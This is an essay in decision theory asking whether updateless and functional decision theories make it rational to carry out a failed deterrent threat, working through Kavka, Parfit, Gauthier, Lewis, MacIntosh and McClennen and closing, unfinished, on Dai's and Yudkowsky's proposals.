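# Whether updateless decision theories make it rational to carry out a threat

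## Threats that are worth making and not worth carrying out

A defender may be able to deter an attack only if he really intends to retaliate, even though retaliating after an attack would help nobody, including him. It then seems rational to form the intention but irrational to act on it, a combination that Derek Parfit called "rational irrationality" in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some newer theories, including updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), evaluate a whole plan of conduct rather than a single act, as older theories do, so proponents of the newer theories can argue that the retaliation itself is rational.

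### A deterrent that needs a real intention

Gregory Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* describes a superpower, N, in a nuclear standoff with its rival. N believes that threatening retaliation is the only reliable way to prevent a nuclear attack or nuclear blackmail. N is confident that the threat will work if N really intends to carry it out. It also recognises that if a surprise attack destroyed it, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. A second strike would kill many millions of innocent civilians and set back the recovery of the whole world. It might also add enough fallout, ash and dust to the atmosphere to wipe out the human race.

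Deterrence depends only on what the rival believes, so N could bluff by announcing that it will retaliate and privately resolving not to. Kavka concedes that bluffing is generally a promising course, and that cases like N's will therefore be rare. But some defenders cannot bluff. A person may be a poor liar, or may face a shrewd opponent who knows him well. A government has to settle its intentions in meetings, and leaks or spies may reveal them, as N fears. Philosophers usually assume some transparency in their examples, meaning that others can tell to some degree what an agent would do. Without such an assumption there is no puzzle, because the defender would do best to bluff.

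Most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. An intention to retaliate is unusual because it deters simply by existing where the other side can detect it. Kavka calls such effects "autonomous" because they come from having the intention, whether or not anyone carries it out. If the deterrent succeeds, the occasion for retaliating never arises, so the defender can have excellent reasons to want the intention and no desire at all to retaliate. Kavka traces the trouble to the fact that a deliberate intention is both the end of one act, forming the intention, and the beginning of another, the act it aims at. It usually makes no difference which of the two we use to judge the intention, but it does when the intention is to retaliate.

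As first told, N's problem is a moral one, and such a problem is not always also a problem about rationality. A government that cared nothing for foreigners and longed for revenge might do wrong by retaliating, but it would get what it wanted. To create a puzzle about rationality, Kavka stipulates that the defender has no interest in revenge for its own sake and knows that, once the attack has happened, the reasons against retaliating will outweigh the reasons for it. He also stipulates that the long-run benefits of carrying out the threat, which muddle many people's intuitions, are either absent or too small to matter. A court that punishes one burglar, by contrast, benefits by keeping its threats credible to the next.

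With that in place, three claims each look right, and they cannot all be true:

1. It would be irrational to retaliate after the attack, because this would do harm without enough benefit to make up for it.
2. It is rational to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
3. If it would be irrational to do something in certain circumstances, it is irrational to form the intention to do it should they arise.

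Kavka gives up the third. The philosopher David Gauthier gave up the first, arguing that an act can be rational because the intention behind it was rational. Kavka's main argument uses a case without an enemy. Someone offers to pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. You have good reason to form the intention, but Kavka says that once the money is in the bank, you surely have no reason to drink.

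A fully rational defender who knows that she will have conclusive reasons not to retaliate cannot make herself intend to by willpower alone, but she can hand the decision to someone or something else. Conflict theorists have considered machines programmed to retaliate and officials known to be eager to punish. Kavka adds a third candidate, the defender's own later self. To make her threat credible, she would first undergo some process of re-education that made her willing to retaliate when the time came, and so less rational in one respect.

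### Threats, warnings and the people who keep to them

Parfit takes up the same issue through a theory of rationality he calls the Self-interest Theory. It holds that each person has one ultimate aim, that his own life go as well as possible for him, and that it is irrational to do what one believes will be worse for oneself. Someone who never does so is "never self-denying". Parfit asks what would happen to such people if nobody could deceive anybody else, perhaps because accurate lie detectors had become cheap.

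Parfit distinguishes warnings from threats by the speaker's interests, not by how menacing he sounds. Suppose I tell you that I shall do X unless you do Y. If carrying this out would leave only you worse off, my statement is a warning. If it would leave us both worse off, it is a threat. A strong man who would lose nothing by hurting a weak one can extort whatever he likes with warnings alone, and nobody has any reason to doubt him. Threats are puzzling because a speaker who is never self-denying would not carry them out, and where everyone is transparent, listeners know this. Kavka's stipulations turn N's declaration from a warning into a threat.

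A threat-fulfiller always carries out a threat that has failed, even when doing so is worse for him. Parfit supposes that he is otherwise never self-denying, so he does not *make* threats when he expects that to go badly. Among transparent people who look after their own interests, this disposition benefits him greatly because everyone believes his threats. He can protect himself from aggressors. He can also get the largest share of the proceeds from a joint venture by threatening to wreck it otherwise, since refusing would be worse for the others. He can even enslave people by threatening mutual destruction.

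The defence against a threat-fulfiller is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when refusing is worse for them. A threat-fulfiller will not threaten someone he can see is a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and he would then carry it out, leaving himself worse off.

Parfit explains in an appendix that the dispositions, or standing tendencies, to fulfil threats and to ignore them benefit people in different ways. The threat-fulfiller gains most when nobody else ignores threats, and his gain is somebody else's loss. The threat-ignorer avoids ending up worse off than he would have been in a world without threats, but he never ends up better off. Parfit thinks each person would probably do better to acquire both dispositions, whatever others do. He also thinks that if everybody did so, the result might be worse for everybody, because the risks would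 be greater. He calls those risks small so long as people are transparent and look after their interests in every other respect. But someone may slip, as happens in the example that made this discussion famous.

### The island

Parfit imagines sharing a desert island with the reader, with himself as the victim and the reader as the villain. Both are transparent and never self-denying. The villain then makes himself a threat-fulfiller. He has a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces Parfit to toil for him by regularly threatening to explode it. He must leave Parfit's life worth living, because otherwise it would no longer be better for Parfit to give in. Parfit can't escape by killing the villain, because the bomb explodes automatically unless the villain regularly dials a secret number.

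Parfit's one way out is to make himself, visibly, a threat-ignorer. The villain could have forestalled this by threatening in advance to disregard any such change, but he foolishly did not, so the change would end the slavery. There is a small danger that the villain will make a new threat anyway, though doing so would clearly be worse for him, and Parfit's gain from changing is large and nearly certain. On the Self-interest Theory, it is therefore rational for Parfit to make the change. He assumes that he can do so only by changing his beliefs as well, so he brings himself to believe that it is always rational to ignore threats, and the slavery ends.

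Then, by bad luck for both men, the villain briefly forgets that his former slave has changed. He wants a coconut that Parfit has just picked, and out of habit he threatens to blow them both to pieces unless Parfit hands it over. Parfit knows that the villain carries out his threats and that refusing will be far worse for him than giving up a coconut. But he now believes that it is rational to ignore threats, so he refuses, and the villain blows them both up.

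Parfit says that the refusal was not rational, because it is irrational to ignore a threat when one knows that doing so will be disastrous for oneself and better for no one. He grants that the person who refuses is not irrational, since that person acts on a belief that it was rational to acquire, and he calls someone in this position "rationally irrational". In a later paper, *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit retells the story and adds a version for readers who suspect that death might be preferable to slavery. In this version, a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving up the coconut would soon bring freedom.

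Parfit's argument has two parts. The first is that the usefulness of a belief is no evidence that it is true. A fatally ill man might have good reason to pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, but he would still be ill. Similarly, a person can have good reason to make himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, and the belief may be false. This seems right, and it defeats anyone who argues directly from the usefulness of the belief to the rationality of ignoring a threat. But it doesn't show that the belief is false. For that, Parfit relies on a second claim, that an act is irrational if the agent knows it will be disastrous for himself and good for nobody, whatever plan or habit led to it. He offers the coconut case as a plain instance and expects readers to agree. Anyone who thinks it can be rational to carry out a failed threat has to dispute this second claim.

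Strictly, Parfit's verdict is about the man who refuses, but the same reasoning covers the man with the bomb. He too had good reason to become what he is, and he ends up doing something that is bad for him and does nobody any good. N's retaliation is like his act rather than the refusal.

### The robber and the drug

Parfit credits the idea for his other example to Thomas Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict*. A man breaks into a house and hears the owner calling the police, who cannot arrive in less than fifteen minutes. He orders the owner to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to start shooting the owner's children, one by one, unless he has the gold within five minutes.

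Giving the robber the gold would be irrational, because the family could afterwards describe his car to the police, so he may well kill them all before he leaves. Ignoring him would also be irrational, since he may kill one child to prove that he is serious. The owner has a drug that causes brief madness, and he drinks it. Soon he is reeling about the room, telling the robber that he loves his children, so please kill them. The robber tries torture, and the owner cries out that this is agony, so please go on. Threats cannot influence someone in that state, so the robber can only flee. He also has less reason to kill the owner, who is unlikely to note down the number on his car.

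Parfit says that, on any plausible theory of rationality, it was rational for the owner to take the drug. It was also irrational to wish the drug away while the robber was in the house. But what the owner does under its influence is crazy. The later paper answers the objection that this behaviour is rational because it convinces the robber. In its version of the case, the robber sees the owner drink and already knows what the drug does, so nothing the owner does afterwards serves any purpose. He beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and these acts are only side-effects of a state that it was wise to get into.

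The two stories differ more than their shared label suggests. On the island, the disposition eventually fails, and the act that kills Parfit is the kind of act the disposition was meant to produce. In the house, the disposition succeeds, but the bad acts don't contribute to its success. The islander also reasons clearly from one odd belief, while the man who took the drug can hardly reason at all. A theory might therefore handle one case well and the other badly.

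Rational irrationality means acting irrationally because of a disposition or belief that it was rational to acquire, and it need not involve threats. Parfit's mildest example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She believes that how well her life goes depends only on her happiness, yet she often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She considers this overwork irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and her life would go worse overall, so she thinks it is worth keeping the desire even though it sometimes makes her act irrationally.

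The phrase has a cold war precedent in Schelling's "rationality of irrationality". According to the History News Network, he used it for the policy of deliberately cultivating a reputation for being irrational, which Richard Nixon practised and called the "madman theory". Having the reputation is less risky than being irrational, because a sane leader can still back down. Parfit's characters are transparent, so they can't just pretend to be irrational and have to become so.

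### Acts, dispositions and policies

Decision theorists use a measure called expected utility, which helps to say exactly what separates the intention from the act. To calculate it for an option, they give each possible outcome a number for how good it would be, multiply that number by the outcome's probability, and add up the results. The rational option is the one with the highest total, though it may not turn out best, since a well-judged gamble can lose.

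In this example with invented numbers, peace is worth 0 to N, being attacked without retaliating is worth −100, and being attacked and then retaliating is worth −120. The rival can tell whether N would retaliate. The chance of an attack is 5 per cent if N would and 50 per cent if N would not.

| What N would do after an attack | Chance of attack | Value if the attack comes | Expected utility beforehand |
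|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliate | 0.05 | −120 | −6 |
| Hold its fire | 0.50 | −100 | −50 |

Before any attack, N's prospects are much better if it is a nation that retaliates. A perfect bluff would be better still, at −5, so the example has to exclude it. But if the missiles do land, which is unlikely, retaliating gives N −120 and holding fire gives it −100, so holding fire is better.

The ranking flips because N has learned that it has been attacked. The standard rule is to update on new evidence, which means replacing each hypothesis's prior probability, the one held before the evidence, with its probability given the evidence. On N's prior, there is a 95 per cent chance of peace if N is a nation that retaliates, and that chance makes the intention to retaliate worth having. After the attack, the probability of peace is zero. Kavka considers it part of the normal view of rationality to respond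 to such news, since a sensible agent will change an earlier plan when the stakes are high and relevant new information has come in.

The two best-known theories of rational choice are both act-evaluating, because each judges an act by its expected value given what the agent now knows. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what an act would bring about. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts what an act would be evidence for, so it weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act. Suppose a gene causes both a taste for liquorice and a disease, and liquorice itself is harmless. On EDT, a person who does not know whether he has the gene may have a reason to avoid liquorice, because eating it would be bad news about his health, but on CDT he has no such reason, because eating it would not make him ill.

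The disagreement between the two theories makes no difference to what N should do. Once N knows that the attack has happened, retaliating can neither prevent it nor be evidence that it did not occur. If retaliating is also bad for N from then on, as Kavka stipulates, both theories favour holding fire. Both can still favour acquiring the intention to retaliate, because that is a separate, earlier act with different effects. So on either theory, it can be rational to acquire the intention and irrational to act on it, as Parfit describes.

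An act-evaluating theory assesses the act of retaliation at the moment it is carried out. One could instead assess the agent's disposition or policy. A disposition is part of what someone is like. People can acquire one through training, by self-persuasion or by taking a drug, and others can detect it and react to it. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, such as "if they attack, retaliate; if they do not, do nothing." Someone can work out that a policy is best without having any tendency to follow it. It is also possible to have a useful tendency that no sensible rule would describe, as the owner of the safe does when he burns his manuscripts.

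A policy-evaluating theory, such as UDT, finds the policy with the highest expected value on the prior and calls the acts it prescribes rational. In the table above, the policy that includes retaliation has an expected value of −6, against −50 for the alternative, so the theory calls retaliation rational. Parfit's account needed a favourable assessment of the disposition and an unfavourable one of the act, but here both assessments are apparently favourable. It is less clear whether a theory that judges policies always closes the gap between the best disposition and the rational act, since dispositions and policies are different things and the comparison depends on the prior.

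## Earlier attempts to make the threatened act rational

Long before UDT or FDT, David Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition worth having. His main interest was morality, and in the 1970s he set out to show that it is rational to keep an agreement even when breaking it would benefit the agent more. In 1984 he applied the same reasoning to nuclear retaliation. Ten years later he gave up the claim about retaliation but kept the one about agreements.

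### From the disposition to the act

Gauthier starts from the ordinary view that a rational person tries to maximize expected utility. The ordinary view applies that standard to each act, but Gauthier applies it only to dispositions. He then counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that meets the standard. Stephen Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this step the Inheritance Principle, because the act inherits its rationality from the disposition.

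The idea is most attractive when applied to promises. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, see what they intend. If someone would break any agreement once it stopped benefiting him, others will leave him out of theirs. A trustworthy person loses a little each time he keeps an inconvenient promise, but he gains more from the agreements that others let him join. If trustworthiness is the better disposition, then on Gauthier's view it is rational to keep the inconvenient promise. By the same reasoning, it can be rational to carry out a threat to retaliate.

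Gauthier took those steps in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). Duncan MacIntosh's *Retaliation Rationalized* (1991) sets out Gauthier's reasoning, which starts from the premise that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. It is rational for a nation like N to intend to retaliate, because the intention makes an attack much less likely. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, so Gauthier drops the first of the three incompatible claims about N.

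But the premise equally implies that if retaliating is irrational, nobody can rationally intend it, however useful the intention would be. MacIntosh remarks that Gauthier seems to be inferring that something is true because it would be advantageous if it were. To argue that retaliating is rational, Gauthier describes an agent who chooses his dispositions first and then acts from them. Someone who weighs each act on its own merits can't make a credible threat, so he would benefit from becoming this kind of agent. If his threat then fails, he carries it out. He doesn't need to reconsider, because he allowed for failure when he chose the disposition.

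Gauthier also appealed to consistency. He said that calling an act irrational means claiming that nobody should perform it, but that people who accept deterrent policies "cannot consistently reject the actions they require".

David Lewis answered him in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Lewis accepts the policy, rejects the act, and sees no inconsistency, because his verdicts concern two separate acts: "To form an intention today is one thing. To retaliate tomorrow is something else." The invented numbers for N bear him out. Having the intention improves N's prospects from −50 to −6, and acting on it after an attack takes N from −100 to −120. Anyone can welcome the first change and deplore the second. Lewis treats people in the same way. An officer in a missile field who formed the intention in order to protect his country did right and now stands ready to do wrong, and Lewis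 sees no need for a single verdict on him. (He also thought that the paradox had nothing to do with the nuclear deterrence that the United States actually practised.)

Parfit agrees with Lewis and examines the word "require" more closely. If deterrence works, nobody retaliates, so retaliation can't be necessary to the policy's success. Parfit sets this aside as a peculiarity of deterrence and makes the same point about promises, which people do have to keep. A trustworthy person gets into an agreement because he is disposed to keep it. By the time he keeps it, the disposition has already secured the agreement, and the act is only an unwelcome side-effect. We can agree that things should be arranged so that the side-effect occurs and still think badly of it, much as a patient can accept a drug that causes nausea without thinking well of nausea.

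I think this answers the charge of inconsistency for anyone who assesses acts and intentions separately. N's leaders may still be unable to form the intention by willpower alone, a practical difficulty that Kavka noticed. Parfit allows that they might need drugs or hypnosis, both of which have disadvantages, and that believing Gauthier's theory might make this easier. But he doubts that they could come to believe it just because the belief would be useful, since they would have to persuade themselves that a pointless and suicidal act was rational.

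Gauthier defended the first version of his theory by arguing from its usefulness. He began by accepting the Self-interest Theory, which implies that it is rational for people to believe Gauthier's theory instead, because they would do better if they did. He concluded that his own theory was the true one. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that this argument fails whether or not the Self-interest Theory is true. If it is true, Gauthier's theory is false, because the two are incompatible. If the Self-interest Theory is false, it doesn't matter which beliefs it favours.

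Gauthier later revised his argument so that it no longer relied on the Self-interest Theory. Parfit thought the revised argument still assumed that a useful belief is true, even though Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards false beliefs about rationality.

Gauthier gives a better answer in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), where he rejects the comparison with belief. Beliefs can be judged by their truth, however they were formed, but Gauthier denies that acts have a similarly independent standard. On his account, a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes one's life go as well as possible, counting both the acts it leads to and those it makes possible, and an act is rational if such deliberation supports it. Usefulness is then what makes deliberation rational, rather than evidence that an act is rational. This avoids Kagan's objection, but nothing in the account forces Parfit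 to accept it.

Darwall traces the dispute to whether acts can be judged rational independently of dispositions. For Parfit, a theory of rationality sets an aim, and we can measure acts and dispositions against that aim separately, so there is no reason to expect the best disposition to produce only rational acts. For Gauthier, which acts are rational depends on what a fully rational person would be disposed to choose. Moral philosophers divide in a similar way, some starting from good outcomes and others from the good person. Darwall sees a tension in Gauthier, who starts from the rational person but also thinks that rationality is about getting utility. If utility is what counts, it is natural to ask how much each act will bring.

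### When the disposition has to be worth having

Even people who accept the Inheritance Principle have to say when a disposition must be beneficial for the acts that come from it to be rational. Parfit tries three answers on Gauthier's behalf:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that doing so would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational to act on a disposition if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
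- (C) It is rational to act on a disposition if we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better.

According to A, the islander who refuses to hand over the coconut acts rationally, although he knows that the villain will kill them both. It is enough, under A, that becoming a threat-ignorer was a reasonable bet when he made it. Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion but then moved to B, saying that nobody need stick to a disposition that he knows has failed. Once the islander faces the fatal threat, he knows that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go worse, so B no longer supports his refusal.

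Parfit responds with a version of the case in which the islander would have died some time ago had he not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. The disposition has then benefited him on balance, so B again implies that he should refuse and be blown to pieces, even though the rescue party is already on the beach. Parfit sees some appeal in remaining trustworthy after it has become a burden, but none in dying for a habit of ignoring threats because the habit once saved one's life. He adds that on Gauthier's own view it would now be rational for the islander to try to lose the habit, since a tendency to drop dispositions once they become disastrous would itself be worth having.

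Perhaps the islander chose too crude a disposition, and should have become someone who ignores threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. This may not help because, as Gauthier points out, any exception might have made the disposition less useful in advance. A villain who could see the exception would know to make threats that would be disastrous to ignore.

C avoids both deaths, because the disposition plainly does the islander no good when the bomb is about to go off. C also fits Gauthier's claim that, for the man who drugs himself to defeat the robber, temporary insanity is the rational disposition to have and the actions it produces are rational. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a man acts rationally when he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Hume at least required a rational agent to be trying to achieve his aims, and this man is trying to frustrate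 his own.

The larger problem with C is that it gives up promise-keeping. Trustworthiness benefits people while others are deciding whether to deal with them. But when the time comes to keep a promise, someone who could break it secretly and quickly would do better to become untrustworthy just long enough to do so. Gauthier might say that a truly trustworthy person could not bring herself to break it. Parfit replies that being unable to break a promise only because of one's own disposition does not make keeping it rational. If it did, it would be rational for an islander to die if he could not bring himself to give up the coconut.

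| Principle | Fatal threat, when the disposition has brought no earlier benefit | Fatal threat, when the disposition once saved his life | Promise he could break secretly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refuse and die | Refuse and die | Keep it |
| B | Hand over the coconut | Refuse and die | Keep it |
| C | Hand over the coconut | Hand over the coconut | Break it |

The same principles can be applied to N. A supports retaliation, and C does not, because a disposition to retaliate no longer benefits N once the missiles have landed. Under B, retaliating is rational if the disposition has prevented enough earlier attacks to outweigh this disaster, but not if this is its first test. It is odd for the answer to depend on N's history, given that N's choice and its consequences from now on are the same in both cases.

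### Keeping promises and abandoning threats

Gauthier's 1994 paper starts with a farmer who needs help with his harvest next week and whose neighbour will need help a week later. She will help him only if she expects him to return the favour. He is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so his reputation doesn't matter to him, and he is a poor liar. He would gain more from her help than he would lose by returning it, but unless he can sincerely assure her that he will return it, they each harvest alone and both do worse.

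Gauthier's test for whether to honour an assurance is whether honouring it will leave the agent better off than if he had never given one. The farmer passes this test, so it is rational for him to help, although by then he would do even better to leave for Florida. The person in Kavka's toxin puzzle passes too, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier points out that people who think it mad to drink the toxin would agree that, if it would win the money, it could be rational to arrange the night before to be strapped to a couch and given the toxin through a timed tube in the morning. He thinks it must then be rational simply to decide to drink it, without spending the night strapped down.

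Carrying out a failed threat does not pass the test, because it leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made the threat. Unlike an assurance, which has to be honoured after it has worked, a threat has to be carried out only after it has failed. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share a lane, and one proposes to stop helping to maintain it because he expects the other to do all the work. The other threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair. If the threat fails and he carries it out, he has no usable lane. Without the threat, he would have maintained the lane alone, which he prefers. N is also worse off, because retaliation leaves it at −120, and the worst outcome without the threat would have been −100.

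In his earlier work, Gauthier held that an agent should carry out a threat if making it was a good gamble at the time. By 1994 he thought that this ignored something she had since learned. She made the threat because she believed it was her best course, and its failure shows that it was not. UDT differs from his later view because it deliberately evaluates the policy using the earlier probabilities.

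The new test also makes it irrational to keep some promises that a person would benefit, on average, from making. Suppose that there is an 80 per cent chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to the first farmer and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth 0, while harvesting alone is worth 5. An assurance has an expected value of 6.4 to him, so he would like to give one. But if the exchange turns out to be worth 0, honouring the assurance would leave him with 0 instead of 5, so it would not be rational on Gauthier's test. His neighbour can work this out. She gets 10 if he returns her help and 0 if he doesn't, so an assurance that holds only 80 per cent of the time is worth 8 to her. She turns it down because she gets 9 by harvesting alone.

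Gauthier relaxes these results for threats and assurances that belong to a standing practice. A firm might make a practice of retaliating against any competitor that cuts prices. A particular act of retaliation may lose money, but it is still rational if the firm is better off with the practice as a whole than without it. Gauthier calls these practices policies, but he means conduct over a series of actual cases, not a rule for every observation the agent might make. He excludes "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on whoever carried them out. No benefits from the rest of the practice could make up for that, so a rational agent could not sincerely make such a threat even if nothing else would save her. N's threat looks like one of these. Gauthier's test also seems open to Parfit's objection to B, because it counts past benefits.

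Gauthier accepts this drawback. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that someone who acts on them will expect her life to go best as judged from every point in time.

### The disposition that is best after the attack

MacIntosh (2013) argues in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* that both of Gauthier's theories fail because of what he calls the reversion problem. Before an attack, N's best disposition is to retaliate, but after the attack it is to hold fire. So if an act's rationality depends on which disposition is best at the time, retaliating is irrational by Gauthier's own principle. N and its rival can both foresee this, so the threat loses its force before N makes it.

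The philosopher Mark Vorobej had already raised this objection to the 1984 theory, and MacIntosh's earlier paper follows the exchange through several rounds. Gauthier replied that N allowed for the possible failure of deterrence when it chose its disposition, and would be counting that possibility twice if it reconsidered. MacIntosh answers that the calculation has changed, because deterrence might still have worked when N chose, and now it can't. Gauthier could say that it is best to be an agent who never reopens such questions, but after the attack it is best to be one who does.

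The 1994 theory has the same trouble with promises. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the farmer would do best to form a new intention not to help her. MacIntosh concludes that both theories call the same acts rational as the ordinary theory does. Gauthier replied in a letter that an agent whose commitments lapsed in this way would not have the most advantageous way of deliberating. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks that Gauthier never described a way of deliberating in which commitments would not lapse, because the agent's desires stay the same and keep supplying a reason to revise the commitment.

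I find this the most damaging objection to the 1984 theory, because even if we grant Gauthier the Inheritance Principle, he cannot conclude that retaliation is rational. But the objection assumes that N may reassess its dispositions in light of the attack, so a theory that gave a principled reason against reassessing them would escape it.

MacIntosh also objects that the 1994 theory guards against an unlikely disaster by accepting a much more likely one. In N's case, forgoing the threat improves the worst possible outcome from −120 to −100 but lowers expected utility from −6 to −50. Someone who cared only about the worst case would choose this way, and Gauthier gives no general defence of doing so.

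The second charge is that the theory is inconsistent. N could give itself the intention to retaliate, for instance by having its leaders brainwashed. Doing so would be rational because it would make things go better, but MacIntosh thinks that the theory also forbids it, because the resulting intention is one the theory counts as irrational. Parfit would not see a contradiction here, since he thinks that it can be rational to cause oneself to be irrational, as the man with the safe does. The charge holds only against someone who thinks that it is irrational to cause oneself to have an irrational intention.

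### Following the plan because one adopted it

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) deals with agents who choose in several stages and may later prefer to depart from the plan that looked best at the start. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want to do at each later stage and considers only plans she expects to carry out. A resolute chooser adopts the best overall plan and follows it because she adopted it, even if she would otherwise have come to prefer something else.

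A sophisticated N sees that it would not retaliate after an attack, since −100 is better than −120, so it treats the plan to retaliate as unavailable and is left with −50. It could still build a machine to retaliate for it, which would be worthwhile even if building it lowered N's payoff by up to 44 units, the difference between −50 and −6. MacIntosh observes that the machine's retaliation is not an action of the person who built it, even if the machine works by forcing his finger onto the button, so he need never do anything irrational. Sophisticated choice fits Parfit's view well. Its drawback is that N must use resources to bind itself or, if it can't, face a greater risk of attack.

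A resolute N gets −6 and needs no machine. Gauthier had this advantage in mind when he preferred making up his mind to spending a night strapped to the couch. But if the attack comes anyway, a resolute N retaliates and gets −120 when it could have had −100. The only reason it can give is that retaliation was part of the plan. Gauthier says something similar when he argues that a deterrer should stick to her guns because her policy's expected utility depended on her willingness to do so. Parfit replies, "So what?" and asks why she should remain faithful now.

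Being resolute has real advantages, but they come from having a certain character or from other people expecting one to follow through. To show that the act itself is rational, a defender of resolute choice needs to explain why the original assessment of the plan still has authority after the attack. Resolute choice also requires an earlier plan. Someone who never considered what to do if attacked has nothing to be resolute about, even if her rival correctly predicted how she would respond.

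### Coming to want retaliation

Another way to close the gap is to keep the theory of choice and change what the agent wants. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy is thinking of blackmailing him. If Donald refused to pay and exposed the scheme, both would suffer, and he would be better off paying. Stormy knows this, so it is in her interest to blackmail him. But if Donald is proud and would rather take Stormy down with him than submit, refusing is the rational choice on CDT, and Stormy has good reason to leave him alone if she knows what he is like. Schwarz says that CDT agents "with a vengeful streak" would rarely face blackmail, and that evolution could have favoured people with such desires.

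Retaliating leaves N 20 units worse off, apart from any value it places on revenge. If N values revenge at more than 20 units, retaliation is the better option even after the attack, and N needs neither a machine nor a plan that it would rather abandon.

Schwarz is thinking about how an engineer or natural selection might design an agent, whereas MacIntosh thinks that a rational person would change in this way on her own. On his view, if N wants as little harm as possible and can best achieve this by coming to want something else, it is rational for its desires to change. N would still want to minimise harm, except for harm that it must inflict to carry out a threat it had to make. There is no reversion problem, because N would now want both to retaliate and to keep its new desires. If N discovered that its threat could never have made an attack less likely, the new desire would give it no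 reason to retaliate. MacIntosh believes that in a fully rational agent such changes would happen automatically, just as beliefs change in response to evidence.

Many philosophers would call this bad faith, as MacIntosh expects, but he argues that the accusation leads to contradictions. Lewis raises a different worry in a footnote to his reply to Gauthier. He suggests that to give yourself an intention, you may have to give yourself a desire to act on it, so that acting on it would satisfy one of your desires. But if that desire doesn't fit with your others, the act is rational only in a minimal sense, because it doesn't serve your desires taken as a whole. N's new desire includes an exception to avoid an open clash, but acting on it would still mean killing millions of people for no purpose that N recognised before the change.

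This route also has a simpler drawback. Kavka stipulated that the defender has no interest in revenge for its own sake, and the route works by giving her one. Once she wants revenge enough, she no longer sees retaliating as worse for her, and her threat has become what Parfit calls a warning. Warnings pose no difficulty for act-evaluating theories. But if deterrence fails for an agent who still wants only what N wanted at the start, the fact that a more vengeful agent would have a reason to retaliate does not give this agent one.

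## How updateless and functional decision theory evaluate a threat

Updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) change how N should choose its response to an attack, but not what N wants. Under an act-evaluating theory, N should choose whatever would be best now that the missiles have landed. Under UDT and FDT, N should choose the response that would be best for a nation that decides as it does, taking into account the attacks that this response would prevent.

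### Choosing without updating

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai puts the reader in the place of a decision algorithm, S, which takes all its memories and sensory data as an input, X, and returns an output. Dai treats the world as a larger program that may run S in more than one place, such as in an agent's head and in the head of somebody predicting her. S returns the same output for X everywhere it runs, so Dai compares possible outputs by how the whole program would turn out.

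An ordinary agent would first update on X by dropping every possibility that X rules out. Dai omits this step, hence the name "updateless". Suppose that in some possible world X never happens, but somebody there has predicted what S would do if it did. S's output for X still affects that world, and UDT includes that effect when evaluating the output.

In Dai's first example, counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that she would have handed over $100 on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the $100. On UDT, she should pay, even though paying brings her nothing now. If Omega never errs, an agent who starts with $100 and would pay can expect, before the toss, to end up with an average of $5,050, while one who would refuse can expect only her original $100. Someone who carries out a failed threat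 similarly accepts a loss for the sake of a benefit in circumstances that she knows did not arise.

At first Dai had the algorithm choose only its output for the input it had received. This can go wrong when the best output for one input depends on the output for another. Suppose that somebody tosses a coin, shows an agent the result and lets her ask for $10 or $20, but pays nothing if she would have asked for a different sum had the coin landed the other way. If she expects that she would have asked for $10, she should now ask for $10 as well, and she may get stuck with the smaller sum. Dai's solution, in 2010, was to choose a whole policy at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out the procedure. For each policy f, the agent calculates

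EU(f) = Σ M(f, h) × U(h)

The sum runs over the possible histories of the world, h. U(h) is the utility of h, and M(f, h) is the probability the agent assigns to h occurring if she follows policy f. She picks the policy with the highest total and after each observation does what that policy prescribes. The formula doesn't depend on what she observes, so she never has to repeat the calculation if she remembers the policy she chose.

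Deterrence can also depend on several responses at once. Suppose an attacker can come by land or by sea and picks whichever N would leave unanswered. If N assumes it would not answer an attack by sea, it gains nothing from being ready to answer one by land, and vice versa. But a policy of answering both would deter the attacker. The two versions of UDT agree when N has only one kind of attack to consider.

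### The output of a decision function

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a theory with much the same purpose that stays closer to CDT. Its forerunner was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory. Dai wrote his own proposal partly because he thought Yudkowsky was unlikely to publish that theory soon. Days after Dai's proposal, Yudkowsky summarized timeless decision theory in one sentence in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009): choose as though you controlled the logical output of an abstract computation.

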